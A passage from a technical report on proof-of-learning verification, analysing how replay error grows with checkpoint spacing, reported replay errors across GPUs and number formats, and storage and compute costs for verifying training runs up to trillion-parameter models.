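A measurement at one spacing therefore cannot identify the growth law. An error of 0.35 at k = 390 would fit a constant bias, a 1 percent amplification, or the square-root law with a one-step error of 0.018. The ratio of the errors at two spacings is more useful. From 100 to 390 steps, the error grows about 2-fold under the square-root law, 3.9-fold under the straight line and 19-fold with amplification, while the damped error rises by only 7 percent.

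Even testing several short checkpoint intervals can be misleading, because training may amplify errors in only a few directions. For example, noise might spread evenly over ResNet-20's 270,000 weights while errors grow by 5 percent a step in a single direction. That direction would receive only about 0.2 percent of the noise (1/√270,000). After 100 steps, its error would be about 0.0008, negligible next to the 0.010 from all the others. After 200 steps, it would reach 0.10, while the others would have risen only to 0.014. A prover who had tested intervals only up to 100 steps would have seen an almost perfect square-root curve.

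### What the measured endpoints allow

The one-step and whole-run errors that Jia and colleagues measured give a rough growth rate. If the error were proportional to k^p, the ℓ2 figures for ResNet-20 would imply:

p = ln(0.955 / 0.001) / ln(78,000) ≈ 0.61

For ResNet-50, p is about 0.53. Both values are close to the 0.5 of the square-root law, but this is weak evidence for the law because the whole-run errors are close to the ceiling.

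The simplest version of the square-root law does not fit ResNet-20. The square root of the run's 78,000 steps is about 279, so a one-step error of 0.001 would grow to only 0.28 by the end. Even a one-step error of 0.002, the top of the reported spread, would reach 0.56, compared with the measured 0.955. The one-step figure is already the largest of the run. For ResNet-50, the spread is too wide to exclude the simple law.

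Something must have increased ResNet-20's error, but the effect could have been small. A constant bias of 1.2 percent of the one-step error would be enough, as would an amplification of 0.0025 percent a step. Either would leave the error at k = 390 at about 0.02, as under the square-root law. At the other extreme, the error could have grown in a straight line and reached 0.955 after 955 steps, or grown by 1 percent a step and reached 0.955 after about 490. In both cases, it would then have stayed near the ceiling for the rest of the run.

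All these histories have the same two endpoints, but their predicted errors at a checkpoint interval of one epoch range from 0.02 to nearly 0.4. A prover using that interval would have a comfortable margin at the low end of the range and almost none at the high end.

### How momentum changes the growth

The recursion above describes plain gradient descent. With the momentum that Jia and colleagues used, each step also updates v, the running sum of past gradients:

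v_(i+1) = 0.9 v_i + ∇L_i

W_(i+1) = W_i − η v_(i+1)

An error in one gradient now affects many later steps. If the gradient is wrong by g, the weights are off by ηg after the first step, 1.9ηg after the second and 2.71ηg after the third. This error approaches 10ηg. We therefore have to track the difference between the two runs' running sums as well as the difference between their weights.

Momentum makes random noise look much more like a bias. On a flat loss, with independent gradient errors and a one-step error of 0.001, the error would be about 0.017 after 12 steps, 0.093 after 100 and 0.19 after 390. The error at 100 steps is close to the 0.10 that a straight line would give, although the noise is entirely random. The square-root law becomes visible again only at longer intervals, where the error roughly doubles between 100 and 390 steps. Momentum alone could therefore explain why ResNet-20's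 whole-run error was too large for the simple square-root law. At this rate, the error would reach 0.955 after about 9,000 steps.

Momentum's effect depends on where the noise enters. Noise from different image crops or from rounding in the gradient calculation enters momentum's running sum. On a flat loss, momentum would not increase noise added directly to the weights, such as z_t in the equation of Jia and colleagues, because that noise does not enter the sum.

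Momentum also changes the effect of curvature. With a momentum of 0.9, errors on the ridge in the earlier example grow by about 6.5 percent a step instead of 1 percent. Momentum helps in narrow valleys, because errors start to grow only when the curvature exceeds 3.8/η, rather than 2/η. *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2021) extends the approach of Hardt and colleagues to training with momentum. Ahn and colleagues also cite earlier findings that accelerated methods, which use a related technique to converge faster, are unstable when gradients are inexact.

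### Learning rate and weight decay

The learning rate multiplies the curvature in the factor 1 − ηh, so a lower rate brings the factor closer to one and weakens both amplification and damping. If errors in ResNet-20 were growing by 1 percent a step before the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its value after epoch 100, they would then grow by 0.1 percent a step, assuming the curvature and noise stayed the same. The error after 390 steps would fall from 0.34 to 0.024, which is close to the square-root law's value.

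Hardt and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between two runs over the whole of training. For a non-convex loss, if the learning rate falls steadily and is at most c/t at step t, this limit grows as a power of the number of steps, T^(βc), rather than exponentially. Within a short segment late in a run, the rate hardly changes, so the main benefit is that it is already low.

Weight decay pulls both copies of the model towards zero and therefore towards each other. Hardt and colleagues find that it reduces the maximum growth factor from 1 + ηβ to 1 + η(β − μ), where μ is the strength of the decay. At typical settings, such as a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, the direct effect shrinks the difference between the copies by only about 0.4 percent over 390 steps.

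### Evidence for exponential growth

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, observed exponential growth. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units to recognise handwritten digits. They made several copies of its starting weights, changed each weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and measured how far the copies moved apart. Every step used the entire dataset, so batches added no randomness and each epoch was a single step.

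At a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off, as the recursion and the ceiling predict. The average Lyapunov exponent over 50 starting points was about 0.68, so the distance roughly doubled at each step.

A learning rate of 10 is a hundred times the usual starting rate for a ResNet. At low rates, no starting point led to exponential growth, and the change to exponential growth occurred at rates between about 1 and 10. Jiménez-González and colleagues found the same general pattern with other small networks and datasets, including CIFAR-10, but they leave small-batch training to future work. The exact threshold depends on the curvature, so it may differ in other models.

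A threshold of this kind would explain why Jia and colleagues, replaying 12 steps at a time, saw a clear increase in error only at a learning rate of 1. If an early error doubled at each step, it would grow about 4,000-fold over 12 steps. If it grew by 1 percent per step, it would increase by only 13 percent, which they could easily have missed.

### Evidence for damping and saturation

Theory gives some reason to expect damping late in training. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that training is probabilistically stable at a point exactly when the Lyapunov exponent there is negative. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a similar theorem for minima of the loss, but notes that the exponent is hard to use outside their immediate neighbourhood. A model in the middle of training has not settled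 at a minimum, so neither result guarantees damping for most of a log.

Kwok and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with identical batches, image augmentations and deterministic computation. Without interference, the copies stayed exactly the same. The researchers then disturbed one copy once and trained both to the end, for about 25,000 steps.

Early in training, changing a single weight by an amount well below the level of hardware noise was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Copies disturbed 0.5 percent of the way through training, about 125 steps in, were already much more likely to reach compatible solutions. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about 10 percent the size of the initial weights to separate them.

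Kwok and colleagues judged whether two models were compatible by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights. If the loss rises along that line, the models are in different valleys. But compatible models can still have very different weights, and a proof-of-learning verifier compares weights.

In their fine-tuning experiments, they took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, disturbed it almost at the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and trained it for 20,000 steps. The disturbed and undisturbed models ended up in the same valley but 39.4 apart in ℓ2 distance. A disturbance 1,000 times as large increased this distance only to 40.4. If errors had followed the linear recursion throughout, the distance would also have been 1,000 times as large.

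For ResNet-20 trained from scratch, they likewise found that the distance hardly depended on the size of the disturbance, and it did not grow exponentially over training. They conclude that the linearised theory does not describe these runs and that its failure needs further study.

This result is evidence against exponential growth over a whole run, but it provides little evidence about the first 100 or 390 steps after a checkpoint, so growth within a segment could still be exponential. If errors grew by 5 percent a step, an error that started 100 times smaller than another would need only about 95 extra steps to reach the same size. Both could approach the ceiling within a few hundred steps, and a plot covering 25,000 steps would show only the slow growth that followed.

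A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start, made training more stable, as did a wider and shallower network. The optimiser Adam made training less stable and left the copies further apart. The paper's main text and appendix give opposite results for batch size and weight decay.

To find a model's growth law, a prover could replay training from the same logged checkpoints for 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps and plot the median error against the number of steps on logarithmic axes. Square-root growth would appear as a straight line with a slope of one half, while a constant bias would give a slope of one. Amplification would bend the curve upwards, and damping or a ceiling would flatten it. The prover would need to repeat the test early and late in training, because the same model can follow different laws at different stages.

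## What do later measurements on other models and hardware show?

Later researchers found much smaller errors over a single step than Jia and colleagues did in 2021. They also found that errors were at least ten times larger when the verifier used a different GPU model. We learn little about how error grows with the checkpoint interval, because each team measured a non-zero error at only one interval. For language models, the published errors are either exactly zero or shown only in a plot.

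### Replaying one step of small networks

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, give the most detailed figures. They trained four small networks using stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 0.01:

- a network with one hidden layer, for tabular data (1,601 weights)
- LeNet, for handwritten digits (61,706 weights)
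- a small transformer, the design behind modern language models, for film reviews (657,758 weights)
- VGGmini, for CIFAR-10 pictures (5,742,986 weights)

They saved a checkpoint after every step, replayed each step ten times and recorded the largest ℓ2 error.

In ordinary 32-bit precision, no error exceeded about 10⁻⁶. The transformer had the largest error, although VGGmini has almost nine times as many weights. Raising the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten.

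For LeNet on a single GPU model, the error was about 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers near 0.1 are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so one weight of that size could cause the whole error if it were off by one gap. If the affected weights were nearer 0.01, where the gap is eight times smaller, about 100 of them would have to be off by one gap. Most of LeNet's weights therefore probably matched exactly. This is plausible because a single step changes each weight only slightly, and rounding the new weight usually removes any error in the last digits of that change.

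By contrast, Jia and colleagues reported a one-step error of about 0.07 for ResNet-20, or 70,000 times the largest 32-bit error here. The networks and software differ, but rounding during computation is unlikely to explain such a gap by itself. This makes it more likely that unlogged flips and crops, or the rounding of saved weights, caused much of the error in 2021.

### Shorter number formats

Mixed-precision training does much of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format to save time and memory. Suliman and colleagues tested two such formats, float16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of numbers but stores fewer significant digits. The largest one-step errors in ℓ2 distance were:

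| Network | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| VGGmini | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Transformer | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Not reported |

Float16 stores the digits of a number in ten bits and bfloat16 in seven, so rounding in bfloat16 is 2³ = 8 times coarser. The errors for LeNet and VGGmini rose by close to this factor (7.4 and 8.1). The error for the smallest network rose 29-fold, but the reported spread of its bfloat16 error is about 40 percent of the error itself.

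The number format affected the error much more than batch size or model size did. LeNet's error was several thousand times larger in bfloat16 than in 32-bit precision, so a tolerance based on 32-bit tests would be far too strict for a bfloat16 run. Even so, the largest error in the table is less than 1 percent of the 0.07 from 2021.

### The same GPU and a different one

Suliman and colleagues also created LeNet logs on one GPU model and replayed them on another. They used an RTX 4090, a consumer card, and a Tesla V100, an older data-centre card. The table shows the order of magnitude of the largest one-step error:

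| Training | Same GPU model | Different GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, batch size 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Ordinary, batch size 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic, batch size 100 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The errors were of the same order whichever card created the log.

Ordinary training uses auto-tuning, which runs short speed tests to pick a kernel for each operation. When Suliman and colleagues turned it off, the reproduction error on the same hardware and software fell to zero.

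However, turning it off made the error between the two cards about ten times larger. Differences between the cards' kernels can explain why some error remained, but not why it increased. Suliman and colleagues do not try to explain individual error sizes, partly because Nvidia's GPU software is closed source.

A prover who tests deterministic training on one machine may therefore measure no error and still fail a check on another machine. With ordinary training, a verifier who measured an error of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 and used that as the tolerance would similarly reject an honest log from a V100.

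One comparison used a longer interval, k = 100. Honest errors there differed tenfold, which Fang and colleagues attribute to replaying on the same machine. The ratio between machines was also about ten in the one-step LeNet test.

If a different GPU had added a constant bias at each step while the noise on a single GPU was random, the bias would have grown 100-fold between one step and 100 steps, and the noise only tenfold. The ratio should then have risen from ten to about 100. The similar ratios are evidence against such a bias, but the evidence is weak because they come from different models and teams, and Fang and colleagues inferred which machines the other group had used.

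The effect of a tenfold larger error on checkpoint spacing depends on the growth law. To keep the error at its old level, a prover would have to make the interval:

- 100 times shorter under the square-root law
- 10 times shorter under straight-line growth
- about 230 steps shorter if training amplifies errors by 1 percent a step and exponential growth has set in

How error grows over successive steps also determines whether a tiny one-step error stays harmless. An error of 10⁻⁷ would take a million steps to reach 0.1 if it grew linearly, but only about 1,200 if it came from random noise amplified by 1 percent a step. Suliman and colleagues replayed one step at a time, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

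### Language models

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used a much longer interval. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They ran all their experiments on four Nvidia A40 GPUs, so they did not compare different GPU models.

They define reproduction error relative to the length of the update. For a segment from W_t to W_(t+k), with W′_(t+k) as the verifier's result, the relative error is:

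r = ‖W′_(t+k) − W_(t+k)‖ / ½(‖W′_(t+k) − W_t‖ + ‖W_(t+k) − W_t‖)

The double bars denote ℓ2 length. The numerator is the usual reproduction error, and the denominator is the average length of the replayed and logged updates. If both updates have length 10 and their endpoints are 1 apart, r is 0.1. If they have equal lengths but are perpendicular, r is about 1.4. r reaches its maximum of 2 when they point in opposite directions.

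Choi and colleagues measured honest replay as a baseline for detecting undisclosed training data. They tested the first, tenth and last segments of the run, with four random seeds. They plot the distances between the logged and replayed weights but give no values in the text. They tested only one checkpoint interval, so the experiment can't show whether a 100-step replay would have been more accurate.

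The paper is also known for a verification cost as low as 1.3 percent of the original training computation, but this figure excludes replay. It covers cheaper tests that look for signs that the model has recently seen the claimed data. The verifier computes the loss on samples equal to 1 percent of the data, four times over, and each loss takes about a third of the computation of a training update:

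4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 0.013

Replaying just one of the 18 segments would add about 5.6 percent.

The newest measurements cover much larger models. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 steps of language-model fine-tuning with zero error. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion weights, each accounted for 900 steps over three runs, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5-14B accounted for 300 steps in one run. All seven runs used bfloat16 and AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles weight decay separately.

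Training updated only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. For the 14-billion-weight model, the verifier replayed 60 segments of five steps each. It used deterministic operations and restored the optimiser's state, the random-number state, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data.

The result also shows that coarse rounding does not by itself cause reproduction error. Bfloat16 gave the largest errors in the tests by Suliman and colleagues, but two runs that round identically at every step stay identical. No noise enters the replay for training to amplify, so a longer interval should also give zero error. Xia and colleagues compared replays of five and ten steps, but they were measuring replay time.

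Their method requires the same type of GPU and the same software on both sides, and they did not test training replay across GPU types. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system with a similar requirement. Because some layers may have no deterministic version on a given chip, the system lets the prover save those layers after every step and the others less often.

### Studies that assume an error without measuring it

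Several other papers on checking training logs allow for reproduction error but do not report how large it is for an honest log. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) use proof-of-learning logs to dispute claims that a particular example was in a model's training data. They suggest a tolerance wide enough to absorb differences between machines. Their published distances compare an original model with one from an altered log, so they do not measure the error of honest replay. They also record whether the program flipped each picture, which removes one source of unlogged randomness.

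Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, assume that the noise between two checkpoints never exceeds a fixed bound, B. Their formula has one noise term per checkpoint instead of one per step, so B would have to depend on the checkpoint interval. They do not need to measure B for their own scheme, in which the verifier trains on synthetic data instead of replaying the logged batches.

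In *DePoL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose approximate matching, so that small reproduction errors do not count as mismatches. A slower second check protects honest provers whose results fail to match. The paper's abstract does not give the size of the errors.

### Which results are comparable?

The table lists the honest replay measurements:

| Study | Model and optimiser | Number format | Prover and verifier GPUs | Steps replayed | Error |
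|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suliman and colleagues | Four small networks, SGD | 32-bit | Same model | 1 | Up to about 10⁻⁶ (ℓ2) |
| Suliman and colleagues | The same networks, SGD | float16 or bfloat16 | Same model | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ (ℓ2) |
| Suliman and colleagues | LeNet, SGD | 32-bit | RTX 4090 and V100 | 1 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ (ℓ2) |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, optimiser not stated | Not stated | A40 | 1,000 | Plotted only |
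| Xia and colleagues | LoRA on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, AdamW | bfloat16 | Same type | 5 (largest model) | 0 |

Suliman and colleagues' comparisons between GPUs and between number formats are the most reliable, because they kept the network and the distance measure the same. Comparing their raw errors with those of Jia and colleagues is useful only because the gap is so large. Suliman and colleagues do not report a reference distance, so we cannot normalise their errors to judge a smaller difference, such as a factor of two.

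We also can't convert their results to the relative scale that Choi and colleagues use, because that requires the length of each update. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of length 1 moves the weights by 0.01, so an error of 10⁻⁸ is a millionth of the update. If the gradient's length is only 0.01, the same error is a ten-thousandth of the update. Kong and colleagues use another scale, the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of weights. On that scale, LeNet's error of 10⁻⁸ would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²¹.

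Raw error and error relative to the length of the honest update can grow differently with the checkpoint interval k. Suppose the raw error grows as the square root of k while the update grows in proportion to k. Going from 100 to 400 steps would then double the raw error but halve the relative error. If the update also grew as the square root of k, the relative error would stay the same. A study that varied the interval would therefore need to report both the raw error and the update length at each k.

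## What does checkpoint spacing cost in storage and verifier compute?

Storage grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. For ResNet-20, the smaller image classifier in the 2021 experiments, the saved weights take up 216 MB with a checkpoint every epoch and 84 GB with one every step. How spacing affects the verifier's computation depends on how the verifier chooses segments to replay. If it replays a fixed number per epoch, shorter segments reduce both the work and the share of the run that it checks. If it replays a fixed share of the run, spacing doesn't change the amount of work.

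### The costs for ResNet-20

A run of T steps with a checkpoint every k steps produces T/k checkpoints. If the weights in one checkpoint take up |W| bytes, the log needs:

storage = (T/k) × |W|

ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. At 4 bytes each, |W| is 1.08 MB.

Under the largest-updates check, the verifier replays Q segments of k steps in each epoch of S steps. Its computation, as a share of the original training, is:

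compute share = Qk/S

The third cost falls on provers with private data, who must hand over the examples used in the replayed segments. Jia and colleagues calculate how much of the dataset this is likely to be. If every example is equally likely to appear in any batch, the verifier needs a given example with probability Qk/S in each epoch. Over E epochs, it needs the following share of the dataset at least once:

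data share = 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

The table applies the three formulas to the ResNet-20 run, with T = 78,000, S = 390, E = 200 and Q = 1:

| Checkpoint interval (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training compute | Share of dataset handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% | 40% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7 GB | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 390 | 200 | 216 MB | 100% | 100% |

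For a fixed Q, the product of storage and the compute share is constant (216 MB when Q is 1), so halving the checkpoint interval doubles the storage and halves the verifier's work.

When checkpoints are saved once per epoch, as Jia and colleagues recommend, each epoch has only one segment, so a verifier who replays the largest update in every epoch repeats the entire training run (last row). To save computation, the verifier would have to skip some epochs or ask for more frequent checkpoints.

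Verification exposes much of a private training set even when the checkpoint interval is short. At k = 12, the verifier does only 3.1 percent of the training computation but sees all except about 100 of the 50,000 pictures. Even at k = 1, it sees about 20,000 of them, because it replays 200 batches of 128 pictures from different epochs.

The storage formula counts only the weights. Also saving the optimiser's momentum, which has one number per weight, doubles the storage to 168 GB at k = 1 and 432 MB at k = 390. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), which proposed a similar log before proof-of-learning was named, also doubles its storage estimate when the optimiser needs such information.

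The training data and the list of images in each batch take up the same space at any checkpoint spacing. A prover who expects a later check must keep the training data, about 154 MB of uncompressed images. The list takes another 40 MB at 4 bytes per entry. Together they are almost as large as the saved weights at k = 390, but negligible compared with them at k = 1.

Larger models need proportionally more storage. ResNet-50, with 23.7 million weights, would need 19 GB at k = 390 and 7.4 TB at k = 1, again without optimiser state.

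Timings by Nguyen and colleagues support the assumption that replay takes about as long per step as training. They replayed ten 50-step segments from three small networks of about 300,000 weights each. The segments contained 1.5, 5 and 12 percent of the three networks' training steps, and replaying them took 1.5, 5.5 and 12.6 percent of the training time.

However, their whole procedure took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. The verifier spent most of that time on a full reference run, which it used to set the tolerance and build a separate statistical test. The compute formula doesn't include this kind of preparation. A verifier that checks many logs of the same kind could spread the preparation time over all of them.

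### Replaying a random share of the run

In the table, a shorter interval makes verification cheaper only because the verifier replays fewer steps. To separate the two effects, suppose the verifier replays a fixed share p of all the steps and picks the segments at random. The run has T/k segments, of which it replays p × T/k. If exactly one segment is false, the chance of picking it is:

(p × T/k) / (T/k) = p

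If the verifier replays a fixed fraction p of the segments, the amount of computation it does doesn't depend on the checkpoint interval k. With p = 10 percent, the verifier of the ResNet-20 run could replay 20 of 200 segments at k = 390, 200 of 2,000 at k = 39, or 7,800 of 78,000 at k = 1. In each case, it does a tenth of the training computation and has a 10 percent chance of finding a single false segment.

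Jia and colleagues give an example of this in their argument for checking the largest updates. If a log has one false step and the verifier replays 200 of the 78,000 steps at random, its chance of finding that step is 1 in 390. Checking the largest updates can do much better when the false step is unusually large, but relying on that rule carries other risks.

Closer checkpoints make the verifier more likely to sample a false part of the log when that part spans several segments. Suppose the prover never ran one whole epoch of ResNet-20. At k = 390, that epoch is a single segment, and a 10 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of including it. At k = 39, the epoch makes up ten segments, and the chance of sampling at least one is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At k = 13, it makes up 30 segments, and the chance is about 96 percent. The verifier replays 7,800 steps in all three cases, but shorter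 segments spread those steps across more places in the run.

A verifier looking for widespread cheating needs less computation when segments are short. If a share s of the segments is false, the probability that a random sample of n segments misses all of them is at most (1 − s)ⁿ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 segments are enough to catch at least 95 percent of logs in which a tenth of the segments are false. That number does not depend on the segments' length. For ResNet-20, replaying 29 segments would take 14.5 percent of the training computation at k = 390, 1.45 percent at k = 39 and 0.04 percent at k = 1.

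These figures assume that every false segment fails when the verifier replays it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues with ten replayed segments, 31 to 49 percent of logs missing a tenth of the training passed, compared with a predicted maximum of 35 percent. With 30 percent missing, 2 to 4 percent passed, and with half missing, none did.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* also finds that shorter blocks of steps make tampering that affects many steps easier to detect. It recommends choosing the block length as a security setting, together with the share of blocks to check.

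Shorter segments also make a problem easier to locate, since a failed check at k = 39 narrows it down to 39 steps. They let the verifier finish sooner by using more machines. At k = 390, a 10 percent sample consists of 20 segments, so at most 20 machines can work at once, and each runs 390 steps. At k = 39, 200 machines can run 39 steps each. Reproduction error also has fewer steps in which to build up, which may allow a stricter tolerance.

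Verifiers who choose their segments independently will duplicate some work. In *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning system for blockchains, each member of a committee picks its own random stages of training to replay. If ten members each replayed 10 percent of the stages, they would do as much computation as one full replay but have only a 65 percent chance of finding a single false stage.

### Sending and deleting checkpoints

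Random sampling reduces the number of checkpoints the prover must send. The verifier needs every checkpoint in the log to find the largest updates, so at k = 1 it would receive 84 GB of ResNet-20 weights to replay 200 steps. If it picks 200 steps at random instead, it needs only the weights before and after each one, or about 432 MB.

The prover may not have to keep the other checkpoints either. Nguyen and colleagues propose that it publish a cryptographic commitment to each epoch's checkpoints, which prevents later changes. It then learns which segments the verifier wants, keeps those and deletes the rest. The table shows the storage for their networks with about 300,000 weights:

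| Network | All checkpoints | One epoch at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for physics data | 2,312 MB | 140 MB |
| Image classifier | 292 MB | 60 MB |
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds pictures) | 697 MB | 74 MB |

For ResNet-20 at k = 1, one epoch of weights takes 421 MB. If the prover kept only that epoch and 200 random steps, it would need less than 1 GB instead of 84 GB.

The prover must not be able to infer from early selections which later segments the verifier will skip. If the verifier announces a fixed number of selections during training, the prover knows after the last one that the rest of the run will not be checked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, so that the prover cannot use past selections to predict future ones. They have not yet built this part of the system.

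### Storing the weights in 16 bits

The prover can halve the storage by rounding each weight from 32 to 16 bits when it saves a checkpoint, as Jia and colleagues did. For ResNet-20, that reduces the log to 42 GB at k = 1 and 108 MB at k = 390.

The prover continues training from the unrounded weights, but the verifier has only the rounded ones, so its replay starts with a small error. The size of that error after k steps depends on whether training damps or amplifies it. The checkpoint at the end of the segment is also rounded, which adds a second error to the comparison.

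We can estimate the size of the starting error. Near a typical ResNet-20 weight, 16-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding causes a typical error of 0.00006/√12, or about 0.000018. Over 270,000 weights, the ℓ2 distance is:

0.000018 × √270,000 ≈ 0.009

This is about 0.0001 of the reference distance and an eighth of the one-step error that Jia and colleagues measured, so it made little difference to their results. But it is thousands of times larger than the one-step errors of 10⁻⁶ or less that Suliman and colleagues later measured in 32-bit training of other small networks. When replays are that accurate, rounding the checkpoints could become the main source of error.

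A prover could avoid the starting error by loading each rounded checkpoint and continuing training from it. The prover and verifier would then start from identical numbers, and the verifier could round its result before comparing it. However, this would slightly disturb the prover's training at every checkpoint.

### A trillion-parameter model

The 2020 forerunner took about 134 million weights as the size of a large network. A language model with a trillion weights has more than 7,000 times as many. To estimate the storage for such a model, we need several assumptions:

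- The prover trains for one million steps in a single pass over the data.
- The run lasts 100 days, so each step takes about 8.6 seconds.
- A checkpoint without optimiser state holds only 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes each. It takes up 2 TB.
- A full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB.
- The prover keeps one uncompressed copy of every checkpoint.

The figure of 14 bytes per parameter comes from *TierCheck* (2026), which describes a system for saving large language models during training. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the optimiser file holds a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages of past gradients. For each parameter, these three values take 4 bytes each and the 16-bit weight takes 2, which makes 14 bytes.

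| Checkpoint interval (k) | Checkpoints | 16-bit weights only | With optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 PB | 14,000 PB |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20 PB | 140 PB |
| 250 | 4,000 | 8 PB | 56 PB |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 PB | 14 PB |

Other estimates of the size of a full checkpoint are similar. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, puts a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimiser state. A table in its *Benchmark Suite Results* gives 18 TB. Test results in StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* imply 16.7 TB for a model with 1.25 trillion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter.

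Leaving out the optimiser state would cut storage to a seventh, but the verifier could no longer replay training accurately. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls this state essential for restarting training, and *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes or noisy updates without it. But *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports that restarting with a fresh optimiser state did not significantly change training.

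Even if that finding holds more widely, it does not directly help a verifier, because a restarted run can produce an equally good model whose weights differ from those in the log. Weights-only checkpoints would work if the prover also reset its optimiser and reloaded the 16-bit weights at every checkpoint. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, this run would need about a thousand resets, which could do more harm than an occasional restart after a fault.

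*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, avoids a full replay by having the verifier check only some of the segments. Checking a 1 percent sample would take about a day on the original cluster. Even a single segment would require substantial hardware, since MLCommons treats 1,024 parallel processes as a reasonable minimum for training a model of this size.

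However, the prover would reveal much less of its data than in the ResNet-20 example. With only one epoch, the share of data revealed equals the share of training recomputed, so a 1 percent sample exposes about 1 percent of the data.

Moving the checkpoints is a bigger problem. At k = 1,000, a 1 percent sample has ten segments. Each needs a full checkpoint at the start and at least the 16-bit weights at the end, for a total of 160 TB. At k = 100, the same number of steps spans 100 segments, and the total rises to 1.6 PB. By comparison, the training dataset for Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, was about 63 TB, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

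The checkpoint interval can also affect training speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* divides training into blocks of steps and the model into groups of layers. Recording blocks of 8 steps made fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model 17 percent slower, while blocks of 16 steps made it 11 percent slower. Moving from 8 to 16 steps reduced storage by only 13 percent, from 206 to 179 GB per 2,048 training examples, because the system also saves the values that pass between groups of layers at every step.

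### How this compares with current practice

Developers of large models already save checkpoints about as often as proof-of-learning might require. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps. They chose this interval with the Young–Daly formula, which balances the time spent saving against the work lost when a machine fails. *BitSnap* (2025) describes saving every few hundred steps as typical for large models.

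Glenn Lockwood of the storage company VAST Data analysed checkpoints on its customers' systems in *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*. The analysis covers 931 training jobs with models of roughly 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters. The median checkpoint interval was 10 minutes, or about 70 steps in our example. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) describes an 800-billion-parameter run that saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes, or about 280 steps at the same speed. These figures include only checkpoints that reached shared storage. Developers may save more often to drives inside the training machines.

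In the 931 jobs, model size explained only about 8 percent of the variation in checkpoint interval, and cluster size about 2 percent. Lockwood concludes that users seem to choose the interval arbitrarily. If so, many could probably change it to suit a verifier.

Shared storage could also accept checkpoints more often. Lockwood's 2025 analysis found that checkpoints were written to it at 50 to 200 GB per second. At those speeds, a 14 TB checkpoint takes between 70 seconds and 5 minutes to write, about as long as 8 to 32 training steps. Training can continue during the write, although the Apertus team noticed a small slowdown while saving in the background.

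The main difference is how long developers keep checkpoints. To recover from a failure, developers need only a recent one. The team on the Aurora supercomputer kept two full checkpoints and overwrote the older one each time. They also saved a permanent copy of just the weights every 1,000 steps. For our trillion-parameter run, this approach would require 28 TB for the full checkpoints and 2 PB for the weights. A complete proof-of-learning log at the same spacing would need 14 PB, because the prover has to keep the optimiser state as well.

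Storing this much data would take little power compared with training. Lockwood describes a 40 PB storage system that draws 26.4 kW. At that rate, 14 PB would need about 9 kW, roughly as much as five of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs by his figures. A log with checkpoints every 100 steps would need about 92 kW, as much as 48 GPUs, while a cluster training a model of this size may have more than 10,000 GPUs.

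## How wide must the tolerance be, and when is it too wide?

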